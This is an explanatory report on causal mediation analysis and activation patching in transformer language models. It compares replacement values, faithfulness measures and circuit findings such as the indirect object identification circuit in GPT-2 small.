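# Causal mediation analysis in large language models: its limits, and how robust and flexible it is

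## What does causal mediation analysis measure inside a language model?

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that takes other routes. It comes from statistics and epidemiology, where a typical question is how much of a drug's benefit comes through one of its side effects. Since 2020 researchers have applied it to language models, where the cause is a change in the input text, the outcome is a change in the model's prediction, and the mediator is an internal part of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the operation, including activation patching, causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts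 the whole field of mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a network's internals produce its behaviour, by the kind of mediator each study tests.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. That vector starts a running sum, called the residual stream, at the token's position. Each of the model's layers then adds to the sum in turn.

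Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, mixes what it reads there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies again and adds the outcome. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that recurs throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. If x is the stream on entering an attention layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, the stream leaves that step as

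x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

Because components add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a late component can read what an early one wrote, whatever the components in between have done. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Each one depends on the input and may influence the output, so it is a possible mediator. An analyst can test a single number in an activation vector (a neuron), the output of one attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space.

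### Direct and indirect effects

The definitions of direct and indirect effects predate language models. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992) set out the problem of separating the two in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it the form that interpretability researchers usually cite. The running example in Pearl (2001), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through aspirin.

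Let a stand for treatment and a' for no treatment. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes under treatment, and M(a') the amount without it. The notation Y(a, M(a')) then means the outcome for a patient who receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Y(a) is shorthand for Y(a, M(a)), the ordinary outcome under treatment. The total effect is

TE = Y(a) − Y(a')

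To measure the direct effect, we give the drug but hold aspirin at its untreated level, which blocks the route through the mediator and yields Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'). The indirect effect is harder to measure because there is no variable we can hold fixed to block the direct route. Pearl instead withholds the drug and gives the patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment, which yields Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). We can equally well give the drug and take away the extra aspirin, which yields Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')).

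Both versions change the mediator while holding the treatment fixed, but they can give very different answers. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, and count recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. Then Y(a) is 1, and Y(a'), Y(a, M(a')) and Y(a', M(a)) are all 0. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient shows an indirect effect of 0. Removing aspirin from the treated patient shows an indirect effect of 1, which equals the total effect.

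So the two quantities need separate names, but different papers name them differently. The names in the second column below follow Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, and keep the same meaning throughout this report. The third column adds the names in Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a statistical treatment that explains both versions.

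| Quantity | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | natural indirect effect (NIE) | total indirect effect (Robins and Greenland); total natural indirect effect (Daniel and colleagues) |
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | pure indirect effect (PIE) | natural indirect effect (Pearl); pure natural indirect effect (Daniel and colleagues) |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | pure direct effect (PDE) | natural direct effect (Pearl); pure natural direct effect (Daniel and colleagues) |
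| NIE − PIE | interaction term (INT) | mediated interaction (Daniel and colleagues) |

"Natural indirect effect" thus means one thing in Pearl's paper and another in much of the later work. The chapter *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits Pearl with the quantity in the first row, but his paper defines the one in the second. Readers can only be sure which quantity is meant by checking the formula.

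The total effect is TE = PDE + PIE + INT. NIE already includes the interaction term, so TE also equals PDE + NIE. Daniel and colleagues point out that choosing between the two versions means deciding whether the interaction belongs to the direct or the indirect effect, and that this choice is somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. For the aspirin patient, INT is 1, and PDE and PIE are both 0.

### The nurse and the man

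Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and several of its contemporaries. Their simplest prompt is "The nurse said that". The model continues it with "he" with a probability of about 3.1% and with "she" with a probability of about 22.4%. The outcome Y is the ratio of the two, about 0.14, where a ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Change "nurse" to "man" and the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Because such ratios vary a great deal from prompt to prompt, Vig and colleagues measure the proportional change and not the plain difference:

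TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The total effect is the amount of change to trace through the network, not a measure of prejudice in itself. A model with no stereotype about nurses (a ratio of exactly 1) but the same response to "man" would still show a total effect of 12.1, because "he" is the expected pronoun for a man.

To trace it, take one neuron. In this study a neuron is a single number in a layer's vector at the position of the profession word. Its indirect effect takes three runs of the model:

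1. Run "The nurse said that" and record the ratio, 0.14.
2. Run "The man said that" and store the value of the neuron.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, overwrite the neuron with the stored value, let the later layers compute on from there, and record the new ratio.

The neuron's indirect effect is the new ratio divided by 0.14, minus 1. If the ratio rose to a hypothetical 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, compared with a total effect of 92.6. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues change the input to "The man said that" but hold the neuron at the value it had in the nurse prompt. Any remaining change from 0.14 comes through paths that bypass the neuron. They average these effects over 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

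To study attention heads, they used longer sentences, mainly from Winobias, a collection of examples for testing gender bias in interpreting pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the two continuations are "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is one head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. Most later studies intervene more broadly, replacing everything the head adds to the residual stream.

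Vig and colleagues drew three conclusions, which are now mainly of historical interest because the largest model they tested, GPT-2 XL, has only about 1.6 billion parameters. The first was that the effect is sparse. In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of 10 heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144, and the first six heads selected by a step-by-step search were in layers 4 and 5. On the profession prompts, about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it. The pattern evidently came from training, since a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights showed no comparable concentration among its heads and had a total effect of only 0.12 on the profession prompts, compared with 112.3 for the trained model.

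They also called the effect synergistic, meaning that parts amplify one another. The evidence is strongest for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap comes from using a ratio as the measure. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other measures of bias. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 variant, so the heads seemed to work largely independently.

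Finally, the effect was decomposable, meaning that the direct and indirect effects for the heads nearly added up to the total. This always happens in a linear system but isn't guaranteed in a transformer, where, under that study's definitions, it can happen only if the interaction term is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the prompts, which differed by a single pronoun. Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right, showed the same pattern of few heads with effects that nearly add up. Results were mixed for BERT-type models, which fill in blanks, perhaps because there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words with them.

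### Noising and denoising

Most work since then starts from a pair of prompts. The clean input produces the behaviour of interest, and the counterfactual input is an altered version that does not, or that leads to a different answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". Patching a mediator means replacing its activation partway through a run and letting the rest of the model continue from there. With two prompts, this can be done in either direction.

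In denoising, researchers run the model on the clean input and save its activations. They then run it on the counterfactual input, replace the chosen mediator's value with its clean value, and measure how far the output moves back from "Paris" towards "Rome". If a is the clean input and a' is the counterfactual one, this effect is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the PIE.

Noising patches in the opposite direction. One saves activations from the counterfactual run, patches one of them into the clean run, and records how much the preference for "Rome" drops. This drop is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), the NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance.

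Heimersheim and Nanda read a denoising result as evidence that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a noising result as evidence that the activation is necessary for maintaining it. They warn that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. The two procedures can disagree because everything outside the mediator is in its counterfactual state during denoising and in its clean state during noising.

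In the nurse example, the model runs on the nurse prompt and receives a value from the man prompt. Whether this is noising or denoising depends on which prompt we call the clean input. If the nurse prompt is the counterfactual input, the run is denoising and its result is the PIE. If the nurse prompt is the clean input, the same computation is noising and its result is the NIE (with the sign reversed, and leaving aside the proportional scale).

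In an exploratory study, the analyst repeats the procedure for every layer, head or position and ranks the results. Analysts usually measure the outcome as the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for a competing one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Path patching refines the procedure by letting the replaced activation reach only selected later components, so the analyst can tell whether one head affects another directly or through a third.

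### Indirect object identification

The standard test bed for these procedures is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

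The counterfactual prompts, called pABC, keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and no single name is the right answer, so a component that detects the repetition or acts on it lacks the information it normally uses.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the logits, to identify 26 attention heads in seven groups. The roles below refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

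| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | attend from the second "John" to the first, and mark the name as a repeat |
| Induction Heads | mark the same repetition by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads | carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
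| Name Mover Heads | attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score in the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

A set of components like this, together with the connections between them, is a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by removing everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside the circuit with its average activation over pABC sentences of the same template, which keeps the head's contribution to the grammar but removes its information about particular names. Faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour survives. They measured it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) and F(C) are the mean logit differences of the whole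 model M and the circuit C. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The 87% figure is for 26 attention heads working with all the MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues replaced only attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task. Papers also report faithfulness on different scales. Some give the share of performance kept, so 100% is ideal, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the performance lost, so 0 is ideal.

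Even so, the IOI circuit is about as close to a known answer as we have for a naturally trained language model. Wang and colleagues identified the heads by hand, checked their roles with several kinds of experiments, and knocked out whole groups as well as single heads. Many later studies therefore test their methods on it, and the names of its seven groups of heads are now widely used.

### What is easier than in medicine, and what remains to choose

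In medicine the central quantity, Y(a, M(a')), is an outcome that nobody ever sees. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment one has to treat that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people receive both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl worked out conditions under which the averages can nevertheless be recovered. Roughly, after allowing for measured background factors, the aspirin that patients would take without the drug must carry no further information about how they would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. In the simplest case, with no hidden common causes, the direct effect then becomes a weighted average over aspirin levels m:

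PDE = Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a', m)] · P(m | a')

A study can estimate every term on the right side of the formula, but the formula depends on an assumption that no data on the patients can fully confirm.

This difficulty doesn't arise with a language model, because the analyst can run the same prompt repeatedly with any activation set to any value, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Four runs give Y(a), Y(a'), Y(a, M(a')) and Y(a', M(a)), which are enough to compute every quantity in the first table for that pair of prompts. Unmeasured confounders, such as a patient's habits, are not a concern either, because the input and the weights completely determine the logits. Vig and colleagues consider this the major advantage of the setting.

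However, the analyst has to specify the question in some detail to get an exact answer, and the choice of counterfactual prompt matters most. A patching result concerns only the difference between the two inputs. For the Colosseum prompt, a counterfactual about the Louvre picks out components that deal with the landmark, while an Italian version of the same sentence picks out components that deal with the language. Heimersheim and Nanda go through the possibilities for IOI. Suppose the clean sentence has the names in the order John, Mary, John, so the answer is Mary, the second name. With John, Mary, Mary as the counterfactual, the answer changes to John and its position changes to first. With Mary, John, Mary, the answer also changes to John but stays in second place, so heads that track only the position will show no effect. With three new names, no name is repeated, and many more heads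 show an effect.

The analyst also chooses the size of the mediator. Patching the whole residual stream at one position shows roughly where information sits. Patching single heads or neurons shows this more finely, but it requires many more runs and produces smaller effects. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components. The analyst must also settle on a direction (noising or denoising), an outcome measure, and a set of prompts to average over. The choice of prompts limits the conclusion, because an effect measured on one set of sentences describes the model's behaviour only on those sentences.

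The replacement value also varies between studies. In most of the examples so far it came from a second prompt, but Wang and colleagues used an average over many prompts when they tested their circuit, and other studies use zero or add random noise. Mueller and colleagues regard these as conceptually distinct operations that reveal different kinds of components.

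## How much does the result depend on the replacement value?

Suppose that a component's activation is a single number and that the model's output equals it. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on the counterfactual prompt and 5 on average over a reference set of prompts. Replacing the activation with zero during the clean run lowers the output by 6. Replacing it with the mean lowers the output by 1, and replacing it with the counterfactual value lowers the output by 2.

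All three results are correct because they measure different things. Setting the component to zero measures its total contribution. Setting it to its mean measures how far this prompt moves it from its usual value. Setting it to its counterfactual value measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through it. Only the counterfactual result has the form Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), since zero and the mean need not be the component's value on any input.

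The replacement value can also change which components look important. In the next example, the output is the sum of the component above, called A, and two other components.

| Component | Clean value | Counterfactual value | Mean | Effect with zero | Effect with mean | Effect with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

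When the replacement value is zero, A ranks first and C ranks last. When it is the mean or the counterfactual value, C ranks first and B has no effect.

### What each value removes and keeps

Replacing a component's output with zero removes everything it writes, including any fixed amount it adds on every input, as B does. Later components may have come to depend on that fixed amount during training. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no inherent meaning as an activation, since a neuron's default value may be far from zero.

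Replacing a head's output with its mean over a set of reference prompts keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies among them, so the choice of prompts affects what the experiment tests. For example, a head's mean output over IOI sentences can still carry the information that a name should come next, whereas replacing the output with zero would remove it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and the mean to those who want only the mechanism that chooses between the names.

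A value from a random prompt in the reference set also removes what is specific to the current prompt, but it brings in what is specific to another. When the output equals the activation, the average effect over many draws is the same as the effect of the mean, but this no longer holds when the later computation is nonlinear. Suppose the output is the square of the activation, and half the reference prompts give an activation of 4 and half give 6. Starting from 6, patching in the mean lowers the output by 36 − 25 = 11, while a random draw lowers it by either 20 or 0, which is 10 on average. Patching in a random draw is usually called resample ablation ("ablation" means a replacement intended to remove information), but several papers use the same name for matched counterfactuals.

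A matched counterfactual keeps everything the two prompts share and removes only the difference between them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation, because the new value still depends on the current prompt and may contain information about it. The two prompts must normally match token for token except in a few places. Writing such pairs takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for broad behaviours. Prompts that differ in more respects can enlarge the interaction term.

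Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the input rather than to the mediator. They add it to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of key tokens, such as the subject of the sentence, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restore clean activations one component at a time, which makes the procedure a form of denoising. The noise removes an unknown share of the information about those tokens. It also provides no alternative answer, so researchers measuring a logit difference must choose the competing token some other way.

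Finally, Li and Janson propose an optimal constant, which is the fixed value that does the least damage. Write f(x) for the model's normal prediction on prompt x, and f(x; c) for its prediction with the component set to c. The constant is

c* = the value of c that minimises E[loss(f(x; c), f(x))]

where the average runs over the prompts of the task. Like zero and the mean, c* contains no information about the individual prompt. If the output equals the activation and the loss is the squared error, c* is simply the mean. In a real network no formula gives it, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

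### More parts, or more specific ones

Mueller and colleagues describe the choice of replacement value as a trade-off between recall (what share of the relevant parts a search finds) and precision (what share of the parts it finds are relevant). In their example, subject–verb agreement, a model given "The key" should prefer "is" to "are". If we replace activations with those from "The keys", only the grammatical number of the subject changes, so only neurons sensitive to number will show an effect. The search is precise, but it misses any part the task needs that behaves the same way on both prompts.

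Constants have the opposite weakness, because they reveal parts that affect the output in any way, including parts with no general role in the task. A neuron that detects the word "dog" may raise the score of "is" in sentences about a dog, so removing it lowers performance, but this doesn't show how the model handles agreement in general. Mueller and colleagues place noise close to constants because it also isolates no meaningful contrast. A single intervention for a whole class of inputs, such as all toxic text, falls between the two extremes, but it requires labelled examples and can pick up accidental features of the class.

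Matched counterfactuals suit contrasts between two values, such as singular and plural. When a variable has many possible values, no single altered prompt will reveal every relevant component. Mueller and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues had this problem with gendered words.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson compared the replacement values on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, patching each attention head and MLP block in turn. They measured how far each patch moved the model's predictions from normal. Their matched counterfactuals replaced the names in a sentence with different random names. The middle column below shows how closely each ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched counterfactuals, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows the median component's effect with the optimal constant as a percentage of its effect with that row's value.

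| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual | Optimal-constant effect as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Replacing a value with zero typically does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Using the mean also gives a ranking much closer to the one from matched counterfactuals than using zero does.

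Li and Janson explain the excess damage by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, the introduction of false information. The false information may lead later components to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components. Any replacement that is independent of the prompt deletes all the information the component carried about it. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best fixed value. Li and Janson conclude that any damage a prompt-independent replacement does beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

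The constant also makes small circuits look better. Li and Janson compared the best IOI circuit they found with 1,000 connections under each replacement value. Replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than matched counterfactuals did, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than random prompts. Under optimal constants, the hand-built IOI circuit also came fairly close to the best circuit of its size, whose loss was 29% lower. Under the other values, circuits smaller than the hand-built one had losses 84–85% lower than it did. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the researchers who built the circuit by hand had good reasons for including its parts.

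Li and Janson acknowledge two difficulties. A component that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value, in which case some spoofing remains. And a constant chosen to minimise the loss may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but such mechanisms exist even in the standard example, where GPT-2 small has Backup Name Mover Heads that take over when others fail. The optimal constant therefore measures how well the model could do without a component's information, which may be better than it does in any ordinary run.

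### Noise, token replacement and the choice of outcome

Zhang and Nanda (2023) published what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic comparison of patching methods, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They studied only denoising, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The paper is now mainly of interest for its explanation of why methods disagree.

Zhang and Nanda began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in". In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that the model retrieves such facts in its early and middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts so that they could either add noise to the subject or replace it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. The effect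 had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. When they varied the number of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in the model GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in sentences like the one about Mary and John, either adding noise to it or changing it to "Mary". They restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the outcome, token replacement detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Noise detected no Name Mover Heads and two S-Inhibition Heads, but it found a Duplicate Token Head that token replacement missed. When they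 instead altered the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" alone, almost every method found all three Name Mover Heads.

The disagreement may arise because noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, but under noise the heads give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers, fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist.

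Zhang and Nanda also found that using probability as the outcome measure can hide components. The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right name, so restoring one of them should reduce that name's probability. But after token replacement the probability is only 0.03 on average, so it can fall by at most 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two heads produced a drop of 0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither head was detected. The logit difference can fall below zero, and using it revealed both heads. It also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the scores of all names equally, which is another reason they prefer it.

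Li and Janson later repeated the factual recall experiment, replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise to it. The model's probability of giving the right answer was 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Effects were more concentrated with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the largest recovery under noise was 20.2%. Restoring groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Some of the small, widespread effects in the earlier noise experiments may therefore come from the noise itself.

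### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of test settings. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test to remeasure its faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues had reported as 87%.

The 87% came from replacing whole heads at all token positions except those the circuit specifies. Replacing single connections between components gave much higher scores. Their median was well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. Replacement values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than means did, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Replacing activations outside the circuit at every position lowered the scores further. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning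 that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Even small details of the calculation affected the faithfulness score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher for one order of names than for the other. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt before averaging, rather than averaging the logit differences first. Scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while scoring far above it on some prompts and far below it on others.

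A second experiment shows that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit. It uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a tiny transformer, so the model's algorithm is known. One such model computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in this model matters only because it carries the position of each token. If we replace its value with zero, the model fails because it no longer has that information, but if we replace it with the value from another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit when the replacement value is zero, but not when the value comes from another prompt.

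Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search algorithms on this model, and all three appeared to make mistakes. However, the algorithms replaced activations with those from other prompts, while the answer key had been made by replacing activations with zero. Miller and colleagues used an answer key based on the same kind of replacement as the search, ran all three algorithms on individual connections, and obtained perfect scores. An automated method's score can therefore depend on the settings used to make the answer key as well as on the quality of the search.

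### Comparisons since 2025

Newer studies show that results can still depend on the replacement value, though not every conclusion does. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt give sums that are one too high and the model should follow the pattern. Replacing the outputs of the attention heads identified for this pattern made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the new values were zeros, means over 100 ordinary sums or values specific to each prompt.

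In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks and five models. They found that removing one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks typically damages a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit does. Their main experiments use zero as the replacement value, and the conclusions held when they repeated the work with means.

Weaker effects are less stable when the replacement value changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides a task's inputs into bands and extracts a circuit from each. With resampled activations, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band they came from, in every model. With mean activations, the advantage was no longer significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations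 and not from genuine specialisation. The result with mean activations is somewhat hard to interpret, though, because in the larger models the core shared by all the circuits had close to zero accuracy when means were used.

Whether a small circuit works at all can depend on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, and measures circuits using activations from counterfactual prompts as replacement values. With mean activations instead, circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B (with 64 connections) and Llama-3.2-3B (with 512), but a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits from models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when the test replaced a comparable share of their connections. This is probably because testing a very small circuit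 means replacing activations across almost the whole model, so the choice of values matters more.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares how well the replacement values work for finding circuits. Matched counterfactuals led to better circuits than means or optimal constants, which scored about the same as each other. This weakens the case for optimal constants but doesn't settle it, because the benchmark fitted the constants separately from the search to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fitted the two together. The ranking may also depend on how the benchmark scores the finished circuits, for the reason Miller and colleagues' compiled models illustrate.

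### Activations the model never produces

Many of these disagreements come from the worry that patching puts a model in a state it would never reach by itself. Its response would then not show how the model normally works. Zero and noise seem most likely to cause this problem, but a matched counterfactual may cause it too. Although the component does produce that value on some prompt, the rest of the model is still processing a different prompt, and the combination may never occur without patching. Li and Janson argue that nearly every patch creates such a combination, because the values of the other neurons in a layer almost completely determine the value of any one of them.

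*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point geometrically. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The activations (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. Patching the first number of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. The only convex region that no such patch can leave is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

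To measure the problem in practice, Grant and colleagues compared clouds of natural and patched activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least average distance one must move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. They tested three techniques in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few learned features at a time;
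- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction or a group of directions for a hypothesised variable and swaps the activation's value there.

In all three cases, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The experiment didn't test replacing whole components with zeros, means or matched counterfactuals, so we can't use it to rank them. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

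They consider a divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't change the result of the later computation. Suppose that the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect on later steps. The same idea applies to all the computation after a given layer. If the output depends only on whether a number is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if this creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. However, a change that doesn't affect the final output can still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

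Harm arises when a patch activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their worked example, an activation of four numbers feeds three units. Each unit passes on its result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network chooses class A if the units sum to more than 0, and class B if not. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄. There are two natural activations for each class:

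- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5;
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a sum of 0.

The third unit is silent for all four. Now add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the first two units are silent and the third gives 0.5. The network switches to A, just as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that no natural A activation uses. (The second B activation also switches to A, through a unit that natural A activations do use.)

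Means are also a problem, because an average of natural activations need not behave like any of them. The average of the two A activations here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units inactive, so the network would put the average of class A in class B.

A patch may also cause abnormal behavior that appears only in other contexts. In an extension of the example, the same patched activation produces A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others where natural activations would never produce C. It is infeasible to rule this out, because that would require testing every possible context. Patches along a direction can similarly act through inactive parts of the activation space.

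The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the patch to stay near natural activations. It applies to methods like DAS that learn where to intervene. For each patched activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the variable values which ĥ should have, and call the result h_CL (CL stands for counterfactual latent). They then add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

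The penalty's first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and its second term shrinks as their directions align. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without reducing interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often a swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. In a small artificial network with ten classes, training used the penalty alone and applied it only to the directions for the hypothesised variables. This cut the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, lower divergence was also associated with higher accuracy on classes outside the training set.

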